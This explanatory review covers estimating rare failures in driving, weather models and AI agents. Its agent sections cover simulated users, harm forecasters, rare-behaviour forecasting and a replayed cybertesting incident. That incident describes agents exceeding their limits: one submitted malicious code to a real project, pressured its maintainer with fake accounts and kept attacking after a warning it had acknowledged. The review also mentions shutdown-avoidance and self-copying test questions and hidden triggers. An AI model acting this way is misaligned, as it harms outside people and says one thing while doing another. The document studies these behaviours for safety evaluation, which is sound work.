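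In a test where the only goal was to cause crashes, filtering out steps judged unable to lead to a crash removed 80.5% of the training runs entirely and 99.3% of all steps. According to the paper's theorem, this should reduce the random variation in the learning signal by about 99.3% too. The network trained on the remaining steps learned to cause crashes, while the same algorithm trained on all the data made no progress. The filtering is safe only if it never discards a step that could lead to a crash.

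To estimate a crash rate, the network must produce crashes that give a precise estimate, not just as many as possible. Its reward for a run $x$ is

$$r(x)=-C(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\frac{p(x)}{q_b(x)}$$

Here $C(x)$ is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, $p$ is the probability of $x$ in ordinary traffic, $q$ is its probability in the adversarial traffic the network is learning to create, and $q_b$ is its probability in the traffic used to train the network. The average reward over the training runs is $-\int C\,p^2/q\,dx$, so maximising it minimises the variance of the crash-rate estimate. The penalty is therefore largest for crashes that are likely in ordinary traffic but rarely produced by the network.

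Feng and colleagues kept $q_b$ fixed during training. When they instead trained the network on the traffic it was creating, crashes became more frequent but the estimated crash rate was too low.

On a simulated two-lane highway, 1 run in 6.3 million ended in a crash in ordinary traffic, compared with 1 in 310 in adversarial traffic, making crashes about 20,000 times as frequent. Estimating the crash rate with a 30% margin of error required 91,000 runs on average in adversarial traffic and 190 million in ordinary traffic, so adversarial traffic reduced the number of runs by a factor of only about 2,100. The reduction is smaller than the increase in crash frequency because the adversarial estimate needs about 290 crashes, while the ordinary one needs about 30. Crashes in adversarial traffic are weighted unequally, and a few with large weights can dominate the estimate.

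The two estimates agreed, but the ordinary one came from only about 37 crashes in 234 million runs. With so few crashes, the comparison would not reliably detect the error if the adversarial traffic had missed a quarter of the risk.

Feng and colleagues report speed-ups of 1,000 to 100,000 times. The largest came from a real car running the Autoware driving system on two test tracks, surrounded by virtual traffic. Estimating its crash rate took 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other. With ordinary traffic, either track would have needed more than 20 million runs. Nobody could do that many to check the result, so the simulated comparison is stronger evidence that the method works.

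### Hazards outside the search space

Each of these driving searches mainly changes how other road users move. None can close a lane or put a police officer in a junction. Feng and colleagues describe six layers of driving conditions and say their study mainly covers moving objects and road geometry. They leave out the layer for temporary changes and events, which would include roadworks.

Waymo's trouble on freeways in 2026 involved that kind of hazard. In June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars because their software had repeatedly failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. According to a state official quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, incidents in May were followed by restrictions and corrective actions, but similar incidents in November led California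 to bar Waymo's cars from freeways. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets, Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

Waymo issued another recall that month, covering all 4,488 of its cars, because they could enter closed freeway lanes (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the company was still working on a remedy and knew of no collisions or injuries from these events. A search that counts only collisions would therefore have treated these drives as successes, even though the cars were entering areas where people might be working.

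The same article describes a recall over hand signals. A Waymo car had a collision after something temporarily blocked its view of an officer whose directions it was following. Waymo had already updated the software. A search would have to vary the officer's signals and what the car could see of them, as well as the traffic, to find this failure.

These reports show that closures kept causing trouble after they became a known hazard, but they don't describe how Waymo tested for closures, so we can't conclude from them that its searches missed closures. A search for such failures could vary the spacing of cones, hide a sign behind a truck or leave part of a closure unmarked, and count entering the closed lane as a failure. Someone still has to think of these variations first, or collect enough examples of real closures to find them.

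### Asking an optimistic model for its own extremes

The weather study *Gray Swan Factory* takes the same kind of search to its limit, using a model that is known to be too mild. To turn Hurricane Fiona into a storm like Hurricane Sandy, Hakim and Agrawal adjusted the weather two days before Fiona reached eastern Canada in 2022. They used NeuralGCM, which combines physical equations with learned corrections, and gradients to minimise

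$$J=(h-h^*)^2+\alpha\,\overline{(\Delta x)^2}+\text{noise penalty}$$

In this formula, $h$ measures the storm's strength where Sandy struck the US coast (a lower value means a stronger storm), $h^*$ is an extreme target, and $\overline{(\Delta x)^2}$ is the average squared change to the starting weather. $\alpha$ controls how strongly the search avoids large changes.

After 1,000 rounds of adjustment, the simulated storm turned towards the coast and its pressure fell to 919 hPa, compared with Sandy's 940 hPa. None of 1,000 random changes to the starting weather came close. The result depends on $\alpha$, which the researchers chose and which sets the penalty on the size of the changes. With no penalty, the pressure fell to 896 hPa, and with a penalty ten times as strong it fell only to 950 hPa. Hakim and Agrawal say that their method gives no probability for such a storm.

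Without any changes, the same model predicted a much weaker Fiona, with a pressure between 976 and 990 hPa, while the real storm stayed at about 930 to 935 hPa. The model's grid is too coarse to represent a hurricane's core, so the altered storm could be weaker than the same weather would really produce. But a search through thousands of small changes can also exploit the model's errors and create an impossible storm, so it is unclear whether 919 hPa is too high or too low.

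Hakim and Agrawal ran two finer versions of the model from the altered starting weather and got 927 and 929 hPa, so the storm is less likely to be an artifact of the coarse grid. The check is not fully independent, because all three versions learned their corrections from the same reconstruction of past weather. The researchers recommend rerunning the storm in a detailed conventional model.

A search through an optimistic driving model has the same problem. Vista failed to predict most real crashes even half a second before impact, so a search using it would miss many dangerous paths and might find a crash only by exploiting some flaw in the video. Developers can use a more reliable simulator to rerun any crashes the search finds and discard the false ones. If the search finds none, they have nothing to rerun, even though the model's optimism could be why it found none.

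## Testing AI agents: simulated environments and users that are too easy

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools, for example by changing a customer's booking, running a command or sending an email. Testing an agent on live systems is slow and can do damage, so developers often use a second language model to simulate the agent's surroundings. If the simulation leaves out what would go wrong, the agent looks safer than it is, much as robot models make failing actions look successful.

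The simulating model can predict what a command returns and what it changes in the system, play the customer the agent is serving, or forecast whether a proposed action will cause harm. Only a model that predicts a command's effects is strictly a learned dynamics model, since it predicts the next state from the current state and an action. A simulated user supplies only one part of the next state, the user's reply, and is usually a general-purpose model told to play a role, with no special training on how customers behave. A harm forecaster that outputs only "risky" or "safe" is a classifier, though it becomes a dynamics model if it predicts the coming steps before judging them.

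### Commands that change more than the model predicts

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as dynamics models on 400 tool calls from 167 small software environments. For each call, a model received the full stored data, the call and the code behind it, and had to predict the tool's message and every change to the data. The researchers ran the code to get the correct answers.

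All seven models predicted the resulting data correctly at least 99% of the time when a call changed nothing, but only 10% to 23% of the time, depending on the model, when it changed something. Letting the models reason before answering raised that range only to 19% to 25%. In a larger set, with 100 calls for each number of changes, accuracy fell as the number of changes increased.

| Stored values changed | Resulting data correct | Message correct |
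|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98–100% | 57–69% |
| 1 | 53–81% | 27–95% |
| 2 | 22–39% | 33–93% |
| 5 | 1–6% | 27–87% |
| 7 | 6–24% | 11–89% |
| 12 | 0–10% | 23–56% |

The partial recovery at seven changes probably comes from repetitive calls, such as blocking consecutive dates in a calendar, which are easier to predict than several unrelated changes.

Many of the errors were underpredictions. On calls that changed five or more values, models often predicted no change. They also tended to miss side effects, such as a new log entry. One call checked a login code and had to update five values. GPT-5.4 predicted no changes, while the other six models gave the correct message but got at least one value wrong.

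A simulator can return the correct message but have the wrong state, without the agent or anyone reading the transcript being able to tell. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's account, and the real tool also deletes that customer's open orders. If the simulator replies "account deleted" but leaves the orders in place, a later check for missing orders will not find any missing.

A prediction is scored as wrong if any value in it is wrong, and some values, such as the exact time of a login, can't be known without running the code. Such values appeared in 23% to 28% of the failures on calls with three or more changes, so they can't explain most of those failures.

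Training on more calls that change data helped, but leaving out all other calls caused new errors. Liu and colleagues trained a small model on a balanced mixture, and it predicted the data correctly for about 27% of calls that changed something and 99% of calls that didn't. A version trained only on calls that changed data scored about 31% and 96%, but it never gave the correct message when a call failed or changed nothing. An agent using it would therefore get the wrong reply to every failed command. As with crash footage, the training data need ordinary cases as well as eventful ones.

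### Users who volunteer everything

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, directly measured the effect of using simulated users in τ-bench, a set of airline and retail customer service tasks in which a language model normally plays the customer. They recruited 451 people to play the customer in 165 tasks, with three conversations per task, and compared them with 31 language models given the same tasks. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

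The same agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. Its failure rate fell from 36.4% to as little as 22.2%, a reduction of about two-fifths. With most of the general-purpose models simulating the user, it succeeded more often than with people.

Simulated users made the agent's job easier because they tended to give complete information early, write in full sentences and cooperate when the agent made a mistake. When GPT-4o played the user, 1% of its turns had three words or fewer, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% contained a polite phrase, compared with 15%. It suggested another approach in 19% of turns, compared with 8% for people. In one task, a person returning an air purifier gave a name and postcode with no other words, revealed details only when asked, and took eight turns. GPT-4o gave the same details in polished sentences and finished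 in three turns.

The researchers also built a realism score from 0 to 100. It averages four measures of conversational behaviour, one of how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's, and one of how closely the agent's success rates with simulated users match those with people. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while comparing groups of people with each other gave 92.7.

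A high realism score does not guarantee a realistic success rate. To compare success rates, the researchers sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and calculated

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{5}\frac{n_b}{N}\left|\hat p_{\text{sim}}(b)-\hat p_{\text{human}}(b)\right|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of tasks at level $b$, $N$ is the total, and the two $\hat p$ terms are the agent's success rates with simulated and human users. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a realism score of only 60.3, but its error on this measure was 8.1 percentage points, the same as between groups of people. GPT-5.1 had a realism score of 73.5 and an error of 17.2 points. A developer who wants to know how often an agent fails should choose a simulator by this error, and also check its direction, which the formula ignores.

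Making simulated users more difficult does not necessarily make them more realistic. The agent succeeded less often with four models specially trained to imitate users or human behaviour than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following complex role-play instructions. One model sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. In a test on 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. Its realism score fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its error in success rates rose from 18 to 29 points.

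This study is strong evidence that simulated users can inflate success rates, because the tasks and agent stayed the same. It is weaker evidence about harm, since most customer service failures are harmless and the participants were acting out a problem they didn't have. τ-bench's automatic scoring is also unreliable, since people judged the agent successful in 71% of the conversations it marked as failures. Still, a safety test with patient, forthcoming users will probably contain fewer of the confused or tense situations in which an agent might do something dangerous, even if the simulator correctly predicts what follows from each one.

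### Plans that ignore what others will do

Agents also act among people and programs with their own aims. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, studied this with the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players write their orders in secret and carry them out at the same time. If $h$ is the history, $a$ the agent's own orders and $b$ the other players' orders, the probability of a resulting board $o$ is

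$$P(o\mid h,a)=\sum_b P(b\mid h,a)\,P(o\mid h,a,b)$$

The first term inside the sum is a forecast of what the other players will do, and the second applies the rules of the game. A language model trained on recorded games predicted the whole next board correctly 65.1% of the time when given the other players' actual orders, and 20.8% of the time without them. In the phases where units move and fight, its accuracy fell from 30.8% to 1.8%, about what it would get by assuming that nobody else moves.

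Even a perfect model would make mistakes without access to secret orders, so low accuracy here does not prove that a model is optimistic. Letting an agent play inside the model gives better evidence. The agent counted as successful if it kept at least its starting number of supply centres, the territories that players fight over, for ten phases. When the models weren't given the other players' orders, the agent succeeded more often inside the trained models and GPT-6-Sol than in the real game engine. Orders made inside a model also succeeded far less often when replayed in the engine than orders made in the engine. The replay probably exaggerates this shortfall, because the agent couldn't change its orders when the real game departed from the simulated one. This problem doesn't affect the finding that the agent succeeded more often inside the models.

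The overestimate may come partly from predicting a single board. If a neighbour has a 30% chance of attacking, the most likely board shows no attack, so a plan that leaves the border undefended looks safe. Choosing between plans made the overestimate worse. As the agent considered more sets of orders, the predicted gain of the set it chose rose but the actual gain did not, which is another case of the optimizer's curse. Considering more sets did help when the model was given the other players' orders.

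Ni and colleagues recommend planning against a range of possible moves by other players. Asking the trained model to also predict the other players' behaviour raised its accuracy only from 20.8% to 22.9%. They tested plans in one game with fixed computer opponents, so the size of the overestimate may differ in a market or an office.

### Forecasting harm without simulating it

A harm forecaster can still miss the cases that matter, even though it doesn't have to predict every detail of the environment. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models as forecasters on recorded runs of agents. One set of runs came from office-style digital work with rules about access and privacy, and the other came from simulated household tasks. Given the history, the next action and some safety rules, the forecaster predicted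 whether a particular step would be risky. It looked up to six steps ahead in the digital tasks and three in the household tasks, counting the next action as the first.

Several models were fairly accurate but missed many of the risky steps. As with rare crashes, correct "safe" predictions can keep accuracy high when most steps are safe. Zhao and colleagues also found that, six steps ahead and with the full rules, Qwen3.5-27B was more accurate but had lower recall when it predicted the intermediate steps first than when it judged the risk directly.

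Several models' recall dropped sharply after the first step, while their accuracy stayed fairly stable. Some of that drop may be unavoidable, because beyond the first step the forecaster also has to predict what the agent will do, and a yes-or-no answer leaves out harmful actions that are possible but unlikely.

Missing rules also caused some errors. Forecasters received the full rules for a task, rules from other tasks, or, in the household tests, general safety advice. In the household tests, forecasters without the full rules were especially likely to have high accuracy but poor recall. A forecaster can correctly predict that an agent will share a file and still miss the risk because it hasn't been told that the file is confidential.

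The study also calculated risk consistency to check whether warnings were for the right reason. This is the share of steps marked as risky by either the forecaster or the reference labels in which both included at least one of the same broken rules. Missed risks, false alarms and correct alarms that cite the wrong rule all lower the score, so recall and the false alarm rate are still needed to help identify the problem.

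### Whether realistic benchmarks find more unsafe behaviour

If simulations are too easy, more realistic tests should find more unsafe behaviour. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 40 benchmarks and concluded that the more realistic ones consistently report higher unsafe rates than less realistic ones testing similar risks.

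The gap between the failure rates in ToolEmu and OpenAgentSafety can't be attributed to realism alone. In ToolEmu, where GPT-4 simulates the tools, even the safest agent failed 23.9% of the time. In OpenAgentSafety, where agents use real tools inside isolated software containers, they behaved unsafely in 50% to 86% of the tasks where safety was at stake. ToolEmu's figure is for its safest agent only, while OpenAgentSafety's is a range across agents. The benchmarks also used different tasks, tools and scoring methods.

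Other benchmarks in the review don't fit the pattern. WASP, which tests attacks on web agents in realistic settings, found that attacks at least partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases. Agent Security Bench, a less realistic test of attacks on agents, recorded an average success rate of up to 84.3%. WASP also reports that agents often weren't competent enough to complete an attack. A more realistic environment can therefore lower the measured rate of completed harm by making harmful tasks harder to finish.

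Only 5 of the 40 benchmarks used containers or live systems, so the claim rests on few examples. Li and colleagues also ran twelve models on four benchmarks and found almost no agreement among the resulting rankings (0.10, where 0 is no agreement and 1 is identical rankings). The four benchmarks differed in realism, but also in the source of pressure on the agent, the tools available and the scoring.

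Simulated tools can also produce too many failures. When people checked the failures that ToolEmu identified, they judged 68.8% to be real risks. The other 31.2% were false alarms. The review calls this figure a "false positive rate", but that term means the share of safe cases that are wrongly flagged.

The study with human users is better evidence that simulations can be too easy, because it changed the user and kept the agent and tasks the same. Testing the effect of simulated tools would likewise require having one agent do the same tasks in simulated and real software.

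### Replaying simulated cases in real software

Developers can apply that design to their own tests by replaying a sample of simulated cases with real tools, in a disposable copy of the system where a deleted file or mistaken payment does no damage. Most cases will be uneventful, so the sample should include a larger share of the risky ones. It should also include some that look safe, because an optimistic simulator can make dangerous cases look safe.

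Suppose a developer has 10,000 simulated cases and replays 1,200 of them:

| Simulated cases | Total | Replayed | Harmful in replay | Estimated harmful in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator predicted harm | 200 | 200 | 120 | 120 |
| Predicted safe, but the agent deleted, paid or sent something | 1,800 | 600 | 30 | 90 |
| Predicted safe, all others | 8,000 | 400 | 2 | 40 |

The last column scales each count up to the size of its group, as importance sampling does with weights. This gives an estimated 250 harmful cases, of which the simulator predicted 120, so its recall is 48%. It also raised 80 false alarms among about 9,750 safe cases, a false alarm rate of 0.8%. Without the scaling, recall would appear to be 120 out of 152, or 79%, because the sample contains too few of the ordinary cases where the simulator missed harm.

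The estimate depends heavily on the two harmful cases in the last group, each of which represents 20 harmful cases. Chance variation in that count alone could move recall anywhere between about 34% and 56%. Replaying more of the apparently safe cases would narrow this range more than collecting more cases in which the simulator already predicts harm.

What to replay depends on what the developer wants to check. Repeating the same command from the same stored data tests the simulator's predictions one step at a time. Rerunning the agent from the start tests whether the whole simulation gives the right rate of harm. Because agents don't act identically each time, the developer needs several runs per case to separate the simulator's errors from ordinary variation. A conversation with a simulated user can't be replayed exactly with a real person, because the person will respond differently. Zhou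 and colleagues suggest using simulated users to compare agents broadly, then having people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each area to check whether the conclusions hold.

Replay starts from cases that the simulator produced, which is a serious limitation. If no simulated customer gives the wrong account number and then loses patience, the measured recall will not count the harm that could follow. Developers therefore also need cases from real use or human testers, including some in which the agent caused harm or nearly did.

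## Testing AI agents: estimating how often rare harmful behaviour will occur

Even a perfectly realistic test can miss a harmful behaviour if it is rare enough. Suppose an AI agent does something harmful in one query out of a million. A test of 10,000 queries has only a 1% chance of containing an example, but a service that handles a billion queries would produce about 1,000. Even if all 10,000 test responses are harmless, the rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 by the 3/n bound, which is 300,000 harmful responses in a billion.

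Here, the rare events of unknown frequency come from the agent's own behaviour, not from its environment. Whether harm occurs depends on which query arrives and which response the model generates. Both involve chance, the second because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Running each query once shows whether the agent caused harm that time, but not how close it came to causing harm.

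### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, replace the yes or no with a probability for each query $x$, which they call the elicitation probability:

$$p(x)=\Pr(\text{the response shows the behaviour}\mid x)$$

A query that causes harm 1% of the time and one that causes it once in a billion times will both usually get a harmless response, but the 1% rate is a warning sign. To measure $p(x)$, the researchers generate many responses to each query and count the harmful ones. If the behaviour is a particular piece of text, they can instead calculate the probability the model assigns to that text, which takes much less computation.

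Most of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, so the method studies only those. It relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. A central theorem concerns the largest of many independent draws. If its distribution, suitably rescaled, settles into a stable shape as the number of draws grows, that shape belongs to one of three families. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, after converting each probability into a score:

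$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$$

For a Gumbel-type tail, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above $\psi$ falls along a straight line:

$$\ln S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b$$

They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the highest elicitation probability among $n$ queries, they find the score that a share $1/n$ of queries exceeds and convert it back into a probability:

$$\psi_n=-\frac{\ln n+b}{a},\qquad p_n=e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$$

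Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the riskiest 1% have elicitation probabilities above 1 in 1,000,000 and the riskiest 0.1% above 1 in 10,000. The line through just these two points has $a=-5.68$ and $b=-19.5$. Each tenfold increase in queries then reduces $-\ln p_n$ by a third.

| Number of queries | $-\ln p_n$ | Forecast highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
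| 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 6.5% |

With one response per query, this line implies about 1.3 harmful responses per million queries. The 1,000 test queries would have about a 0.1% chance of producing one. A set of 100,000 queries would have a 12% chance, and a billion queries would produce about 1,300 harmful responses. More than 90% of that risk comes from queries rarer than 1 in 1,000, which the test would barely include, so averaging the measured probabilities without extrapolating would usually underestimate the rate.

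The forecast is sensitive to small changes in the measurements. If the riskiest 0.1% of queries had elicitation probabilities above 3 in 100,000 instead of 10 in 100,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would fall from 1.7% to 0.3%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and checked them against much larger sets. For comparison, they fitted a log-normal distribution to all the elicitation probabilities, a fit that common cases influence more than extreme ones. The table gives the typical factor by which each forecast was too high or too low.

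| Quantity forecast | Fit to the ten highest scores | Log-normal fit to all queries |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 47 | 235 |
| Share of queries above a set risk level | 6 | 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one harmful response | 19 | 330 |

The comparison supports fitting the tail separately, but a typical error of a factor of 47 is still large. For the highest probability, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, so some of the others must have been wrong by a factor of more than 100. The share within a factor of ten was 86% when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000.

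The tail method also tended to err on the side of caution, underestimating the highest probability in 34% of forecasts, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. A developer who released a model because the forecast was low would still have underestimated the risk in about a third of these cases.

A second set of tests was closer to an agent's choices. Jones and colleagues gave a model 100,000 sets of instructions, such as acting as a medical or sales assistant, and asked multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a harmful choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal fit. In the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the small test had made the harmful choice more likely than not, the errors were 14 points for the forecasts and 18 for the log-normal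 fit. Choosing an answer is much easier to measure than carrying out a long task, and a model's answers may not match what it would do.

All these forecasts assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. They fail if users find new ways to provoke the behaviour or use the agent for new kinds of work. They also assume that the ten highest scores lie in the extreme tail. If a harmful behaviour depends on a trigger that none of the test queries resembles, those scores contain no information about it. The checks covered increases of up to a thousandfold in the number of queries, so forecasting from 1,000 tests to a billion queries would extrapolate a thousand times further than anyone has verified.

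Rare harmful behaviour is also hard to measure in agents. Jones and colleagues generated 100 to 500 responses for each of 10,000 queries in one experiment, which is practical when a response takes seconds. An agent's task may take hours and involve hundreds of tool calls, and no single piece of text defines success or harm. Importance sampling could reduce the number of samples needed. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that Angell and colleagues estimated the chance of a harmful response to a fixed query by sampling from an altered, less safe version of the model and weighting the results.

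### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Jones and colleagues forecast how risk grows with the number of queries. Low-probability estimation asks for one number, the probability that a random input from a specified distribution $D$ causes a specified behaviour:

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\left[C(M(x))=1\right]$$

$M(x)$ is the model's output, and $C$ is 1 if the output shows the behaviour and 0 if not. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) set up a small version of this problem in which they could check the answers. They used three language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Python code fragments or English words. The models always chose the most likely next token (a word or part of a word), so all the randomness came from the input. The rare event was the model choosing one particular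 token.

They ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution to get reference probabilities, and kept 256 tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. They allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model. With that many runs, plain sampling would produce an average of 0.7 examples of the most common of these tokens and 0.00007 of the rarest.

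Two of their methods used importance sampling. One raised the probability of input tokens that, on average, made the target output more likely. The other moved from one input to another by changing one token at a time, so it could also find tokens that matter only in combination. Both methods fail if the search finds no input that causes the event.

Activation extrapolation doesn't need such an input. It runs the model on ordinary inputs, records the internal activations (the numbers from which the model calculates its output), and estimates how often they would reach the region that produces the target token. Wu and Hilton's main version splits each recorded activation into two uncorrelated parts, $a_i$ and $b_i$, then combines every first part with every second part:

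$$\hat P=\frac{1}{n^2}\,\#\{(i,j): a_i+b_j \text{ produces the target token}\}$$

Pairing parts from 65,536 recordings gives about 4.3 billion artificial combinations, but their frequencies are accurate only if the parts are independent. For example, an event might require two internal conditions that each occur in 1 input out of 10,000, so the recordings would contain about six or seven examples of each. If the conditions are independent, the recordings probably contain no examples of both together, and the event has a probability of 1 in 100 million. If the conditions always occur together, the probability is 1 in 10,000, and assuming independence understates it by a factor of 10,000. A lack of correlation between the parts doesn't establish that they are independent.

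Wu and Hilton found that both importance sampling methods beat activation extrapolation, which beat a simple baseline that assumed normally distributed scores. But their measure of error was infinite for an estimate of zero, so they adjusted every method's estimates before measuring the error. They fitted the adjustment using the true probabilities of other tokens, which a developer estimating the probability of a real rare behaviour would not have.

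### What the 2026 re-evaluation changed

Parulekar and Liu scored the estimates without that adjustment. Their loss compares a true probability $p$ with an estimate $\hat p$:

$$B(p,\hat p)=\int_p^{\hat p}(t-p)\,(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how heavily the loss penalises an underestimate relative to an overestimate by the same factor. At $\alpha=1.5$, the loss is about the same for a tenfold underestimate and a tenfold overestimate. At $\alpha=2$, which is close to Wu and Hilton's measure, the loss is almost five times as large for the underestimate. A further weight stops the more common events from dominating the average.

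In the raw estimates, importance sampling often gave the rarest tokens a probability of exactly zero, because the search found no input that produced them. Wu and Hilton's adjustment had replaced these zeros with small positive numbers. Activation extrapolation avoided zeros but overestimated probabilities, most of all for the rarest events.

Parulekar and Liu also introduced a method that applies multilevel splitting to activations instead of inputs. The levels are defined by how far the target token is ahead of or behind the strongest alternative token, and a distribution fitted to ordinary activations keeps the altered copies plausible. On average, its estimates were closer to the true values than those from the older activation method, but they varied more from token to token.

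The best method depended on how heavily the loss penalised each kind of error. At $\alpha=1.5$, the new method had the lowest loss on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with the older activation method on the two-layer model. At $\alpha=2$, the older method beat the new one because its overestimates were penalised only lightly. A developer deciding whether to release a model that could cause a catastrophe might reasonably prefer the older method, but the new one would probably be better for deciding which of 1,000 possible failures to investigate.

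The new method still has to assume a shape for the tail. In tuning runs, versions that assumed a normal distribution typically had five times the loss of versions that assumed heavier tails. Even the heavier-tailed version badly underestimated some events on one kind of input. Parulekar and Liu attribute this to a mismatch between the assumed tail and the real one. The method may also generate some activations that no possible input would produce.

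The reference probabilities are uncertain too. An event with a probability of 1 in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, which gives a standard error of 48%. This noise is too small to explain the differences between the methods' errors, but it makes comparisons on the rarest events less precise.

These experiments show that researchers can sometimes estimate probabilities thousands of times smaller than sampling can measure, but not yet for agents. The models were tiny, the inputs were random tokens instead of natural requests, and the behaviour was outputting a single token, which a filter could easily block.

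### Why a found failure does not give a rate

Developers can also search for harmful behaviour directly, by optimising a prompt until the model misbehaves or by training the model to reveal what it can do. Like adversarial searches in driving, this gives them examples they can study to fix the behaviour.

Suppose a search finds a prompt that causes harm in half of all responses. If prompts like it make up 1 in a million real queries, they will cause about 500,000 harmful responses in a trillion queries. If they make up 1 in a trillion, they will probably cause at most one. The search result is the same in both cases, so only information about real queries can distinguish them.

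As in driving, importance sampling can turn a search for harmful behaviour into an estimate of how often it occurs, if the original distribution of inputs is known. Wu and Hilton specified theirs exactly, but nobody can do that for the requests people will make of an agent next year.

| Method | What it provides | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | A rate for the tested kind of query | Behaviour much rarer than one in the number of tests |
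| Extrapolation from the riskiest queries | A forecast for many more queries of the same kind | Triggers that no test query resembles |
| Importance sampling over inputs | A rate for a specified input distribution | Triggers that the search cannot find |
| Activation extrapolation | A rate for a specified input distribution | Internal patterns that the fitted distribution leaves out |
| Adversarial search | Examples of failures, without a rate | Failures outside the kinds of input searched |

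Wu and Hilton use a hash function, which scrambles any input into a seemingly random string, to show that an output's probability can be estimated without finding an input that produces it. Finding an input that gives one chosen 256-bit output is practically impossible, but treating the output as random gives a good estimate of its probability, about 1 in $2^{256}$. An AI agent's hidden trigger could be just as hard to find, though whether the agent's activations would reveal it is an open question.

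Jones and colleagues note that optimisation can find failures too rare to matter and can miss others if it searches the wrong kind of input. They suggest considering search results alongside forecasts, since the two methods rely on different assumptions. A severe failure found by a search can justify a fix even if its rate is unknown, because a developer may be able to block it with little effort.

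### Replaying a real incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, was testing AI agents on a hacking exercise with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, reports that nine of those 10 were among 43 runs of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.

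In the most severe run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. This was a supply-chain attack, which aims to reach a target through software the target uses. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed this run from just before the model submitted the code. Agents on long tasks periodically summarise their history and continue from the summary. The researchers added evidence to this summary that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. The model then continued for up to 50 turns. Another program simulated the results of its commands, so nothing reached the internet.

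With all 16 edits in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every observed run. When a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" was also added, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs (12%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 30%).

They also questioned the model directly. After about four edits, it said more often than not that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person, yet it kept attacking when it resumed the task. Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where they had said an attack would cause harm. The size of this gap between answers and behaviour depended on the wording of the question, and it was clear in only three models when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about forecasts based on multiple-choice answers.

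### Conditional rates and deployment rates

The 12% figure is conditional on the agent having already chosen a target, prepared malicious code and then received a warning. The overall rate of harm also depends on how often agents reach that point, just as the expected harm in a rollout depends on how often the rollout reaches a dangerous state.

Suppose the conditional rate is 12% and agents reach this state in 1 task out of 10 million. A billion tasks would then produce about 100 such states and 12 attacks. If agents instead reach it in 1 task out of 10,000, a billion tasks would produce about 12,000 attacks. Running the replay 10,000 times instead of 25 would narrow the interval around 12% but would not help estimate how often agents reach the state.

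Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated hacking exercises to see whether the behaviour went beyond one incident. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six models in 8% or less. This is good evidence that the incident was not isolated. But every exercise began with a summary of failed attempts to solve the task, which probably made such behaviour more likely, so these rates too are conditional on the starting point.

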